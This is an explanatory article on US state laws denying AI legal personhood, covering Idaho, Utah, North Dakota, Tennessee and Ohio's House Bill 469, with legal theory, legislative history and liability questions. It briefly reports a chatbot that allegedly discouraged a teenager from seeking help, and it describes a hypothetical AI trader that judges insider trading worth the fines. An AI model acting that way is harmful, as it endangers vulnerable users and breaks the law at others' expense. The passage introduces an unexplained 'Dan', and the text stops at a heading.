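# US state laws declaring that AI is not a person or cannot own property

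## What legal personhood is and why AI does not have it now

Several US states have passed laws declaring that artificial intelligence (AI) is not a legal person. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, such as the right to own property, sign contracts or sue, and the duty to answer for harm in court. Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022 and Utah the second in 2024, both in statutes aimed mainly at animals, rivers and land. Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's summary of the 2025 bill. Ohio's House Bill 469 of 2025 would also bar AI from owning property, marrying or running a company.

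The law professor Matthew Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls such laws "nonpersonhood statutes". North Dakota probably doesn't belong on lists of the states that have them, though it often appears there, including in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Liebman recounts that North Dakota's legislators considered a ban in 2023, but removed it from the bill and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code.

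### Why a company can own a building

Every human being is a legal person from birth. Corporations, cities and states are legal persons too. Lawyers call human beings natural persons and the others juristic (or artificial) persons.

*Legal Personhood* (Visa Kurki, 2023) traces the idea of nonhuman legal persons to Roman cities, which owned property and made contracts in their own names. Medieval monasteries needed this status more, because monks could not own property and the monastery had to have an owner. Pope Innocent IV declared monasteries to be fictional persons, which could own assets but could not be excommunicated.

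A company with an office building is in much the same position as the monastery. If the shareholders owned the building directly, its ownership would change every time one of them sold a share, and a tenant with a leaking roof might have to sue hundreds of people. Legal personhood lets the company own the building in its own name. Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, gives the smaller example of a vet called Mary, who sets up a one-person company to keep the debts of her practice separate from her own. She can now sign as "Mary" or as "Mary Inc." The company gives her a second set of rights and duties without creating a new being.

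The law treats corporations as persons "because it advances social goals," Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN. Whether a corporation resembles a human being is irrelevant. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) points out that corporate personhood lets investors pool their money and limit their potential losses, and gives people harmed by a company someone to sue.

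Legal persons also differ a good deal in their rights and responsibilities. A baby can own a house, but someone else has to manage it, and no court will hold the baby responsible for breaking a neighbour's window. American corporations have some constitutional rights under a line of Supreme Court cases that began in the 1880s. European business corporations are also legal persons but mostly lack such rights.

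### Two theories of personhood

Lawyers broadly agree on who the legal persons are. They disagree on what the status consists of, and for AI the disagreement has consequences.

Under what Kurki calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties. The American jurist John Chipman Gray gave the classic definition in 1909, "a subject of legal rights and duties", and made clear that having either was enough. This definition does not depend on biology or minds. The philosopher Richard Tur described personhood as an "empty slot", open to anything that can have rights or duties. Some courts have required both. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to recognise a chimpanzee as a person because it could not bear legal duties, which a human baby cannot bear either.

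Kurki's larger objection is that the orthodox theory, which counts anything with a single legal right or duty as a person, misdescribes existing law. Anti-cruelty statutes protect animals, and that protection is a right under the interest theory, which says you hold a right when someone else's duty serves your interests. Yet American judges have consistently refused to call animals persons. The orthodox theory also has trouble with slavery in the antebellum South. Slaves were property and for most purposes nonpersons, but courts tried them for crimes and heard their appeals.

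His alternative, the bundle theory, treats personhood roughly as many property lawyers treat ownership, as a cluster of separate "incidents". The passive incidents, which don't require their holder to be able to act, include protection of life, liberty and body, the capacity to own property, immunity from ownership by others, and standing in court. The active incidents are the power to manage one's own affairs, for instance by making contracts, and liability for crimes and civil wrongs. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood. Adults and corporations have all or nearly all of them, while babies have only the passive ones. The theory is more realistic than the orthodox view, but Kurki concedes that the orthodox view is easier to explain and draws a clearer boundary.

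The orthodox and bundle theories give opposite answers about whether a robot with only one right is a legal person. Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) describes a hypothetical legislature that comes to believe humanoid household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against certain acts of gratuitous cruelty. If the robots' welfare matters for its own sake, the ban gives them a right, and under the orthodox theory each robot is now a legal person, in the same category as General Motors. Under the bundle theory it is not, because its owner can still sell it or switch it off, and it cannot sue, sign contracts or own anything. Its legal status is close to a dog's. Kurki would probably call the robots persons if nobody could own them any longer and they had such wide-ranging protections that trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

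The scope of a ban on AI "personhood" therefore depends on which theory is used to interpret it. The ban rules out even the Robot Welfare Act under the orthodox theory, but it allows many protections short of full personhood under the bundle theory.

### The default position of AI

AI is not a legal person, even in states that have no statute saying so. Software is property that somebody owns or holds a licence to, and when it does something with legal consequences, courts look for the human being or company behind it. For example, when someone buys shares through a computer, the buyer is that person, not the computer. Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* compares the computer to the pen used to sign a contract. Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, wrote in 2025 that no court had yet granted personhood to an AI.

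The closest thing to an exception is a Virginia traffic law that gives small delivery robots on a sidewalk or crosswalk "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel reads this as a grant of rights to robots. Kurki doubts that reading, and his view seems stronger. The same Virginia code refers to the rights of bicycles, and he suggests that both provisions are shorthand for applying existing traffic rules without writing them out again. If a driver destroyed one of the robots, any compensation would presumably go to its owner. Even on Gunkel's reading, the robots would be persons only under the orthodox theory, since they lack nearly all the other incidents in the bundle.

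Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, made the best-known American attempt to win legal recognition for an AI. He applied to register the copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", an artwork generated by a system he had built called the Creativity Machine, and named the machine as sole author and himself as owner. The Copyright Office refused because it registers only works by human authors, and a federal district court agreed. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit also agreed on March 18, 2025 (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). Judge Patricia Millett wrote that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a work "to be authored in the first instance by a human being" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The Federal Circuit, which handles patent appeals,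 had already reached a similar conclusion about inventions by an AI (JD Supra, *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection*, 2025).

The judges in *Thaler* interpreted only one word, "author", in one federal statute, which Congress could amend. They did not decide whether an AI could ever be a legal person, and Thaler's application had not asked for the machine to own anything. The ruling does not stop people from claiming copyright in works they make with AI. Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reported that Thaler had waived the argument that he was himself the author because he had created the machine.

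So the state laws take no existing right away from AI. They block a future grant, and quite a few bodies could in principle make one. Legislatures are the obvious candidates, since they already create juristic persons by the thousand through their corporation statutes. A court could do it while developing the common law. Animal advocates have asked courts for exactly this on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants, and American judges have refused, often adding that the question belongs to legislatures. An agency could do it in a small way by accepting a form; had the Copyright Office said yes to Thaler, a machine would now stand in its register as an author. (A state law could not have stopped that, because the office is federal.)

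Local governments have gone furthest in granting personhood, but to nature, not AI. In 2006 Tamaqua Borough, Pennsylvania, passed an ordinance that counts ecosystems as "persons". Liebman notes that a federal court struck down a similar ordinance from Toledo, Ohio, in 2020. He writes that the Idaho and Utah statutes bind courts, agencies and lawmakers. They bind legislatures least, since a legislature can repeal its own statute by an ordinary vote.

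### The moral case and the practical case

People who want personhood for AI, or at least want to keep the option open, argue for it on two quite different grounds.

The moral case for AI personhood starts from the possibility that an AI system could have experiences. If a system could suffer, its suffering would matter, and legal rights are the usual way to protect those who matter. Some supporters base the argument on a non-negligible chance that AI will soon have the relevant capacities. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness, so the survey is better evidence that the question is open than of what the answer will be. Rost also says that no current system is a strong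 candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think the case fails even if he is wrong about that. They argue that the architecture of today's neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious, and that a conscious one would still have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. They think the swarm-like way the most advanced systems run makes this problem worse.

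Liebman observes that a programmer might one day create billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes. Keeping them in servitude and pain would be an atrocity, but if each of them had a vote, whoever controlled them could swing an election. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes avoiding both problems with a moratorium on research that could produce sentient AI.

The moral case is mostly a case for the passive incidents in Kurki's bundle, and perhaps for only a few of them. Someone who worries about machines suffering could be satisfied with the Robot Welfare Act and not care whether a robot can open a bank account.

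The practical case for AI personhood is about compensating victims, and it does not depend on whether the AI feels anything. Proponents argue that as systems act more independently, they will cause harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen, and victims may find no human being whom a court can fairly blame. If the AI were a legal person, they could sue it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Such a system would need the right to own property as well as the duty to pay damages, because it could not pay without owning anything.

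Kurki adds, in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, that penalties might deter a machine without feelings, provided it pursues goals and can work out that a fine or a shutdown would frustrate them. He imagines an AI that trades shares on its own account and decides that the likely profits from insider trading are worth the risk of fines. When it is caught, it pays the fines and compensation from its own funds, and its designers pay nothing.

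Critics worry about that last detail. In response to the proposal that an AI should carry assets, insurance or a bond, Kalantry argues that nobody can guarantee the developer will have put in enough. The developer will also have more money than it has set aside for the AI, so an injured person does better to sue the developer. Courts can sometimes hold the people behind a company liable for its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they seldom do. One scholar has suggested applying the same rule to AI.

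In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that minimum capital requirements would be ineffective for AI entities. Creating such entities costs almost nothing, so an owner could split one business among many of them, each with very little money. Many would also run on the same underlying model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once, which defeats the pooling of risk. The model's developer is best placed to prevent the defect but bears only a small fraction of the cost under current liability rules.

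These objections are strong when a solvent developer or operator can be held liable. They are weaker when the law has not yet settled who is responsible. Kalantry admits that this happens now, since coders, users and several companies may all have contributed to the harm, and courts are working out their shares of responsibility case by case. Even then, there are alternatives to personhood. Kurki mentions insurance and statutory no-fault schemes, which compensate victims even when nobody is to blame. A California law takes a more direct approach by barring defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it does not settle whether an AI could be a person.

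## Idaho and Utah, 2022 to 2024: AI in laws aimed at animals and nature

The Idaho and Utah laws grew out of a debate over legal rights for rivers, lakes and animals. In 1972 the law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving forests, oceans and rivers enforceable legal rights, then an unusual idea, which supporters now call the rights of nature. Ecuador put it in its constitution in 2008, New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a person, and about fifty American municipalities have adopted some version of it, according to Liebman. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie legal rights so that residents could sue polluters on its behalf, as a parent can sue for an injured child, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho’s lands and animals from ‘personhood’*.

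In a separate campaign for animals, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group, has gone to court on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants since 2013. Its best-known case concerned Happy, an elephant living alone at the Bronx Zoo. New York's highest court ruled against her in 2022, but two judges wrote long dissents in favour of her right to liberty. Nonhuman Rights Project (2024) treats the dissents as a milestone.

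State legislatures began to oppose legal rights for nature. When residents of Orange County, Florida, tried to establish rights for two local rivers, the state passed a law in 2020 forbidding local governments to grant legal rights to plants, animals, bodies of water or any other part of nature. The ban was one provision in a large clean-water act that passed both houses unanimously. The state itself can still give a river rights. Liebman doesn't count the ban as a nonpersonhood statute, because it determines which level of government can grant rights rather than what a person is.

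### Idaho's two bills

In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in the Idaho House of Representatives, introduced House Bill 647, which denied personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". Read literally, that list includes human beings, who are animals, and arguably corporations, as inanimate objects. Apparently to fix this, Nichols introduced a replacement on March 1, House Bill 720, which put "nonhuman" in front of "animals" and added a clause to protect corporations.

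The replacement became section 5-346 of the Idaho Code. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood", regardless of other Idaho laws. Under a saving clause, the section does not revoke the legal personhood of any city, organisation, corporation or other entity that Idaho law recognised before July 1, 2022. The House passed the bill 50 to 17, the Senate passed it 30 to 5, and the governor signed it on March 31, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022).

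Nichols's main concern was the use of land and livestock. She told the House committee that groups were using personhood to keep people from using natural resources. She told the Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that personhood for farm animals would interfere with its business. When a colleague asked whether nonhuman personhood was causing problems in Idaho, she said there were no such efforts there and called the bill "proactive".

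She had to take her examples from other states: a tree in Georgia that supposedly owned a house, an orangutan recognized as a person in Argentina before it moved to Florida, and a planned robot brothel in Texas, whose owners, she said, "were getting ready to give workers' rights to those robots". Only the brothel example involved AI. She also said that children should not be "inferior to artificial intelligences". *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reproduces an email she sent Kalantry years later, which gives a fuller explanation. She wrote that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms", and that giving machines the same standing as humans or corporations would cause confusion in courts and contracts.

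Other senators were mostly concerned with animals and nature. The floor sponsor, Lee Heider, warned that without the bill, someone who kicked a cat across the street could be arrested for kicking a human being. James Patrick said he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count".

### Utah's longer list

Walt Brooks, a Republican in the Utah House, introduced House Bill 249 in January 2024 at a constituent's suggestion. He told a committee that he had laughed at first because it seemed silly to have to define a person. Then he googled the subject and decided that "attorneys and environmentalists" were using personhood as a weapon. He mentioned a river in Brazil, Happy the elephant, and dairy cows, whose artificial insemination activists regard as sexual abuse.

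Six residents spoke against the bill at its first hearing. Nan Seymour, of the group Save Our Great Salt Lake, argued that personhood could help restore the lake, which has been shrinking for years as people divert its water. The drying lakebed releases dust containing arsenic and other toxins. Later, at a Senate committee hearing, John Meier, a Utah citizen, pointed out that personhood gets an entity's interests represented in court, and that corporations already have this advantage.

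Opponents also cited a Utah State University poll in which about 60 percent of respondents supported a rights-of-nature approach to the lake. The poll's wording was narrower, asking about changing water law to grant the lake "its own rights to water", according to Debele in *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*. A respondent could easily support that change without supporting legal personhood for the lake.

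Brooks said that the bill was not originally about the Great Salt Lake. It was not really about AI either. Debele, writing for the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for the rights of ecosystems, called the AI clause "purely speculative" because rivers already had a movement behind them and AI had hardly any. Brooks told Kalantry in an interview that AI might eventually show human-like features but that "basic principles suggest they are not people".

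The House passed the bill by 58 votes to 11. The Senate passed it by 19 to 6, without debate, and it took effect on May 1, 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant legal personhood to, or recognise it in, eleven categories:

- artificial intelligence
- inanimate objects
- bodies of water
- land
- real property
- atmospheric gases
- astronomical objects
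- weather
- plants
- nonhuman animals
- any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being

The last category sweeps up fungi, bacteria and whatever other life the list has missed.

### What the two texts forbid

Utah's law is more carefully drafted than Idaho's. Idaho's sentence is in the passive voice and doesn't say who is forbidden to grant personhood. Utah's names courts, the Legislature, local councils, and any other state or local body with the power to make rules or decide cases. It also covers "recognising" personhood as well as granting it, which matters because judges usually claim to be finding existing law, not making it. Neither law sets a penalty or restricts private people, so a Utah company may still call its chatbot a person.

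Unlike Idaho, Utah defines personhood. In the Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024), the bill as Brooks introduced it, legal personhood means "the legal rights and obligations of an individual", or those of "a person other than an individual". Without the second half, someone might have argued that an AI could not have the status of a human being but could have that of a corporation.

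Even this definition could mean either that a lake or an AI cannot have the full set of rights that a person has, or that it cannot have any rights at all. The Nonhuman Rights Project reads it as a ban on any legal right or duty. Brooks apparently thought it ruled out only the full set. He told the House that legislators could "enhance the rights of other entities like a lake or stream" if they wanted to, and had done so before. Senator Michael Kennedy likewise said that the Legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person.

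Brooks's reading is probably better. Utah's animal cruelty laws and its pet trust law, which lets an owner set money aside for an animal's care, are still in force, and the Legislature showed no sign of wanting to abolish them. Utah could also pass Kurki's imaginary Robot Welfare Act under this reading, whereas the stricter one would require it to amend the 2024 law first.

Read literally, Idaho's saving clause does not protect a company founded in Boise in 2023, because Idaho had not recognised that company before July 1, 2022. A court would presumably avoid this result by reading the clause as a reference to kinds of entity, such as corporations in general, or by holding that a corporation is not an "inanimate object". A wholly new kind of legal entity would be harder to fit within the clause. Utah has no saving clause, but it leaves corporations off its list, and another part of its code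 defines "person" to include them.

Neither state defines artificial intelligence. This makes little difference while every AI system is plainly somebody's property, but it would matter more for a company that an AI system runs. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of such companies.

### Whether North Dakota has a ban

North Dakota's House Bill 1361 began in 2023 as a stronger version of Idaho's law. Before amendment, it declared an individual's rights "superior and not equal" to those of AI, animals, corporations and governments, and barred all of these from receiving personhood "or any right personhood entails". A second section exempted existing corporations and cities. The sponsor, Cole Christensen, said in written testimony that he had read a World Economic Forum article about nature becoming a legal person, and another about AI as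 an inventor.

His supporters mostly wrote about God-given rights, but Richard Jensen, an electrical engineer from Bismarck, had a more practical worry. He wrote that if an AI caused harm and there was no "person and bank account to sue", whoever built it would escape the consequences. This concern about liability shifting, in which a company blames its AI system to avoid responsibility, became far more prominent in later bills. Jensen also wanted to end the personhood of corporations, which most of the bill's supporters did not intend.

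On March 8 the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the ban with a definition of "person", according to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023). In the final version of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), "person" covers individuals, organisations and government bodies, but not AI, animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". The bill passed the House by 85 votes to 5 and the Senate by 47 to 0.

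Liebman is therefore right that North Dakota removed its prohibition, and Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, is wrong to group North Dakota's law with Idaho's and Utah's. Two other sources make the same mistake. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) called the North Dakota measure a bill "banning legal personhood for AI", and the survey *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts it among four such laws.

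North Dakota's definition of "person", which excludes AI, applies throughout the North Dakota Century Code "unless the context otherwise requires or unless otherwise defined". If a state statute says that any person may apply for a licence, an AI may not apply. But the legislature can define the word differently in a later statute, and the definition does not specify how judges should handle claims based on common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case.

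Liebman understates North Dakota's law. He leaves general definitions of "person" out of his study for three reasons: they usually include things rather than exclude them, legislators did not write them with animals, nature or AI in mind, and they are rules for reading statutes. Only the third reason applies to North Dakota, whose definition excludes AI by name and began as a ban. Tennessee's 2026 law also works through the definition of "person", so anyone who counts Tennessee would have to explain why they leave North Dakota out.

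### Do the laws make sense?

The first of supporters' two main arguments is that human rights lose their value if other things share them. Nichols told senators that nonhuman personhood was "devaluing our rights", and Karen Andrews, a constituent of Brooks, said that a definition of "person" covering lakes, puddles and rodents would "change what humanity is".

This is doubtful as a claim about law, since a child's right to a fair trial is no weaker because General Motors has one too. It makes more sense as a claim that people might take human beings less seriously if the law used the same word for them as for a swamp. That could be true, but nobody offered evidence for it, and over a century of corporate personhood is at least some evidence against it.

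The second argument, about property, is much stronger. A right for one party usually means a duty for another. If the Great Salt Lake had a right to water, a farmer upstream would have to use less, which is what the lake's supporters want. Miller (2022), writing for the Idaho Freedom Foundation in *House Bill 720*, defended the Idaho bill on this ground and included technology with animals and natural resources among the things people have a right to own and control. If nobody could own an AI, the company that paid to build it would lose out. Whether the farmer or the lake should get the water is a political question, and an elected legislature is a reasonable place to settle it.

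Liebman, who chairs a programme on justice for animals at the University of San Francisco, thinks the laws are bad, for three main reasons.

The simplest objection is that corporations are still persons. Brooks said that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", but Utah has many thousands of legal persons that are not human beings. In Idaho, Senator Michelle Stennett asked Nichols how she could deny personhood to other nonhuman entities while keeping it for corporations. Nichols replied only that the bill would not interfere with corporations, which was the inconsistency Stennett had asked about. In Utah, Kennedy wrongly said that corporations are not legal persons. Kalantry makes the same objection and adds that both states' laws treat embryos as human beings. She concludes that the legislators' real test is genetic, but a genetic test cannot explain why corporations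 are persons.

A supporter could give a good answer, though the sponsors did not. Corporations are persons because this is useful to human beings, and the law can coherently reserve personhood for human beings and the organisations they use. Kalantry nearly takes this position. She opposes personhood for AI now, both because it has no interests of its own and for the sake of the people it injures. But if usefulness is the test, an AI might pass it one day, so the argument supports refusing personhood today much better than it supports refusing it permanently.

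Liebman also shows that Nichols's examples were largely fictional. No court has ruled on the Georgia tree, and the story concerns the land within eight feet of it, not a house. An Argentine appeals court had cancelled the ruling that made Sandra, the orangutan, a person, and no agreement extended her status to Florida, where she lives in a sanctuary. Houston's city council banned the robot brothel before it opened. Liebman found no sign that anyone involved had proposed rights for the robots, and the company would have had good reason not to, since it would then have owed them wages. The sponsors also claimed that campaigners wanted animals and nature to have the same rights as people, but almost none of them want this.

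This damages Nichols more than her bill. She could have used real examples, such as Toledo, Tamaqua or Happy. There was no equivalent example for AI, and the robot brothel was a poor substitute.

Liebman's most theoretical objection is that the laws fit neither the orthodox theory of personhood nor the bundle theory. Idaho and Utah already protect animals from cruelty, so under the orthodox theory their animals are persons despite the new laws. Under the bundle theory, a ban on personhood has to specify how many rights would amount to personhood. Liebman asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not a right to own property, which cannot be determined from the text of either law.

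A supporter can reply that legislators don't have to follow legal philosophers. Liebman considers a version of this reply, a third theory that "person" just means "human being", and rejects it because it lists who the persons are without explaining why. But a statute often needs only the list. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because a judge would have to resolve the vagueness in an actual case, and Brooks and the Nonhuman Rights Project already disagree about what Utah's definition means.

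### The lawsuit in Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project had asked Utah's governor to veto the bill, and on January 29, 2025 it sued the state. It relied on four provisions of the Utah constitution, including those on the separation of powers and the role of the courts. In its complaint, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) called the law an attempt "to mandate legal conclusions" because judges develop the common law and the Legislature had told them in advance how to decide one question. The group asked the court to strike down the whole law, so a victory for animals would also have removed the ban on AI personhood.

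The State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had no injury of their own that a court could remedy, and that they were asking the court to make policy. The group answered that even if Utah's courts and legislatures never chose to recognise a nonhuman person, that would be different from being unable to.

The group's case looks difficult on the merits. Legislatures often change the common law by statute, and the group accepts in its complaint that they may "create, define, and modernize the law". But it has a fair grievance about where else it can take its arguments. New York's highest court told it in Happy's case to take them to the legislature, and Utah's Legislature then cited that case when it barred the state's courts from hearing them. Having watched two legislatures handle this question, Liebman thinks judges should stop deferring to them on it.

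On May 8, 2025, the court dismissed the case on justiciability grounds. It found the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide and did not rule on whether the law was constitutional. In June 2026, The Regulatory Review still described the case as pending. That could be correct if the group had appealed, but neither Rost nor Liebman mentions an appeal.

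## Ohio's House Bill 469, 2025: no property, marriage or company office for AI

Ohio's House Bill 469 deals only with AI, not with rivers or animals. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican from Licking County, introduced it in the Ohio House on September 23, 2025. Eight days later it went to the Technology and Innovation Committee, which he chairs. Seven of the bill's twelve sections concern safety and responsibility for harm, which the Idaho and Utah laws do not cover.

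### What the bill would do

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving" and that works by data-driven algorithms, rules or other computational methods. The bill also defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that nobody programmed, but Strohacker (2025) pointed out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research office, that the bill does not use the term elsewhere.

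The bill's central provision declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". No AI system may have "any form of legal personhood", whether like a corporation's or a human's, or be considered conscious or self-aware under Ohio law.

The bill would also bar an AI from marrying a human or another AI. Stephen Colbert made fun of this on *The Late Show*, and Claggett answered by showing a reporter a post about a woman in Japan who had just married her AI boyfriend. He told Fox News that his real concern was a spouse's legal powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for a partner. The marriage clause adds little here, because a ban on personhood would already keep an AI from holding those powers.

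The bill would also bar an AI from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any company or partnership, and any such appointment would be void. An AI could not own, control or hold title to property, including bank accounts, intellectual property and digital assets.

Under the bill, "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" is responsible for harm it causes, even when someone has misused it. Developers and manufacturers are responsible for defects in design, construction or instructions, but not solely because someone else misused the AI. The AI cannot be liable. Owners must supervise any system that could reasonably affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so may count as negligence. After a death or serious injury, the owner or developer must notify "the relevant authorities". The bill does not name these authorities or set any fines.

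These clauses are poorly drafted. The bill defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" a system, which includes developers. One sentence then makes developers responsible for any harm, but the next limits their responsibility to defects. The bill does not define "user" or "misuse."

Those gaps would matter in a case like that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Representative Christine Cockley, arguing for a different bill, told Claggett's committee that a chatbot had discouraged him from reaching out for help, according to The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025). Under House Bill 469, parents in that position could argue that the company was an owner and had failed to guard against a foreseeable risk. The company could reply that their son was the user and had misused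 the product.

Developers often describe a system as "aligned", meaning that its behaviour matches what people intend. Under another clause of the bill, calling a system "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" does not "on its own" reduce anyone's liability. Test results could still help a defendant.

The clause on parent companies protects them at least as much as it exposes them. A parent company or major stakeholder owes nothing for violations of the bill unless the injured person proves one of three things:

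- someone deliberately gave an AI subsidiary too little money to pay damages
- someone used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability
- the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies

The next sentence seems to limit this protection. It forbids companies from using their ordinary exemptions from liability to evade responsibility for direct harm by AI.

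### An AI agent earns $10,000

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, earns $10,000 doing bookkeeping for small businesses, and its customers pay the money into an account it operates. Under present law, the agent owns none of it. A bank account is in the name of a person or a company, and the bank owes the money to that account holder, who may owe part of it to someone else under a contract. If a woman in Dayton wrote the agent, runs it and holds the account, the $10,000 is hers and would still be hers under the bill.

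The answer is less clear when the developer, deployer and user are three different parties. Suppose a laboratory in California developed the model, a firm in Columbus built the bookkeeping agent and rents it out, and the woman in Dayton subscribes to it and set it to work. At present, the contracts would determine how the earnings are divided. If she had agreed to give the Columbus firm 10 percent, she would keep $9,000 and the firm would get $1,000, from which it would pay the laboratory's fees.

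The bill attributes everything "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The laboratory developed the system, the firm deployed it, and the woman arguably operated it, but the bill doesn't rank them. A sensible court would probably leave the contracts alone, since the clause is meant to keep money from AI systems rather than redistribute it among people. But where the contracts don't settle the matter, the laboratory would have a new argument for a share.

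The word "managed" is also a problem because, read literally, it would attribute the savings in a pension fund to whoever is responsible for the software that invests them. I doubt any judge would accept that reading, but a better draft would rule it out.

The bill also assigns profits to the person responsible for development, deployment or operation, but assigns responsibility for harm to the "owner or user". If the agent had earned its $10,000 by cheating customers, the laboratory might claim some of the income under one section and blame the user's misuse under another. Missouri legislators rewrote a near-identical bill in committee, replacing "owner" and "manufacturer" with "deployer" and "end-user", which at least gives each of the three parties a name, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*.

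### Companies run by AI

An AI that controls a company has little need to own property itself, because the company can own the property instead. Linda Halsey raised this problem for Idaho in a 2024 article, *Why Idaho Should Revisit its Prohibition of Personhood for AI*. In *Idaho Legislation*, Blomquist, Long and Gladd write that the article discusses how the state's ban may conflict with its treatment of business entities and proposes a measured approach to revisiting the law.

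Idaho denies personhood to AI but gives it to companies, and these rules can conflict. A founder could set up a limited liability company whose operating agreement requires it to follow an AI system's decisions. The company could then buy a warehouse, sign a lease or sue a supplier when the AI decided to. Applying the ban to this company would end its legal existence because of the software it uses, while exempting it would give the AI most of the practical benefits of personhood without making it a legal person.

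The second reading is more natural, since a company is a separate person from whatever directs it. Idaho's saving clause for existing companies doesn't settle the point, because it doesn't cover who may run them. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) likewise notes that the laws already in force don't address whether nonpersons can run corporations. It suggests that someone might set up a company run by AI, which would provide evidence about how AI agents respond to legal incentives.

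Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from holding company office, so a board's vote to make one chief executive would have no effect. The clause would often change little for corporate directors, because statutes such as Delaware's already require them to be human beings. It would matter more for limited liability companies, which have looser rules.

The company-office clause is much less effective against a human figurehead. If a company's only manager is a person who signs whatever an AI recommends, the AI holds no office, so there is no appointment to cancel. A lawyer could argue that the AI "serves" in a "similar role", but the only consequence in the text is that the AI's appointment is void, and the human manager's would stand. The property clause doesn't help either, because the money belongs to the company, which is a legal person. The clause stops Ohio from recognising an AI as a legal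 entity that can control property, but it doesn't stop software from moving a company's funds, as payment software already does.

So Dan escapes both clauses. The liability sections are a greater risk to him. He exercises authority over the system, which arguably makes him an "owner" with a duty to supervise it, and signing papers unread would be good evidence of negligence. The bill would therefore give victims a human to sue without ensuring that a human makes the decisions. If Dan and the company are both poor, the victim would also need a richer party behind them to sue, and there may not be one.

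Ohio's clause might also have little effect on a company from a state that allowed an AI manager, because courts normally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal management.

### Claggett's two reasons

Claggett's practical reason for the bill is to keep humans responsible in court. He told Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, that he wants judges to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". His other reason is religious: he believes that human beings are made in the image of God (*imago dei*) and that a machine is not, however well it imitates them. "It makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak," he said, because speech would not make the donkey human.

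Claggett's donkey example supports his case against AI personhood but weakens his case for declaring AI nonsentient. A donkey feels pain even though, in his view, it is not made in God's image. The doctrine can therefore explain why a creature with feelings might lack human status, but it cannot show that a machine has no feelings. Claggett has used it for both purposes, answering "imago dei" when asked how he could be confident that AI would never develop inner experience, according to The Regulatory Review.

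Corporations are also a difficulty for Claggett, as they were for the sponsors in Idaho and Utah. He could reply that people remain answerable for what a corporation does, but that reply relies on his other reason, accountability. It would also allow AI to have a legal status that kept people answerable.

The argument can also be made without theology. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* treats the basic choice as whether AI is more like a tool or a nonhuman animal, and finds the tool comparison more defensible. This view fits current law well, but it depends on what AI systems are like, so it could become less convincing as they change, whereas Claggett wants a line that holds "forever and always".

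### The hearings
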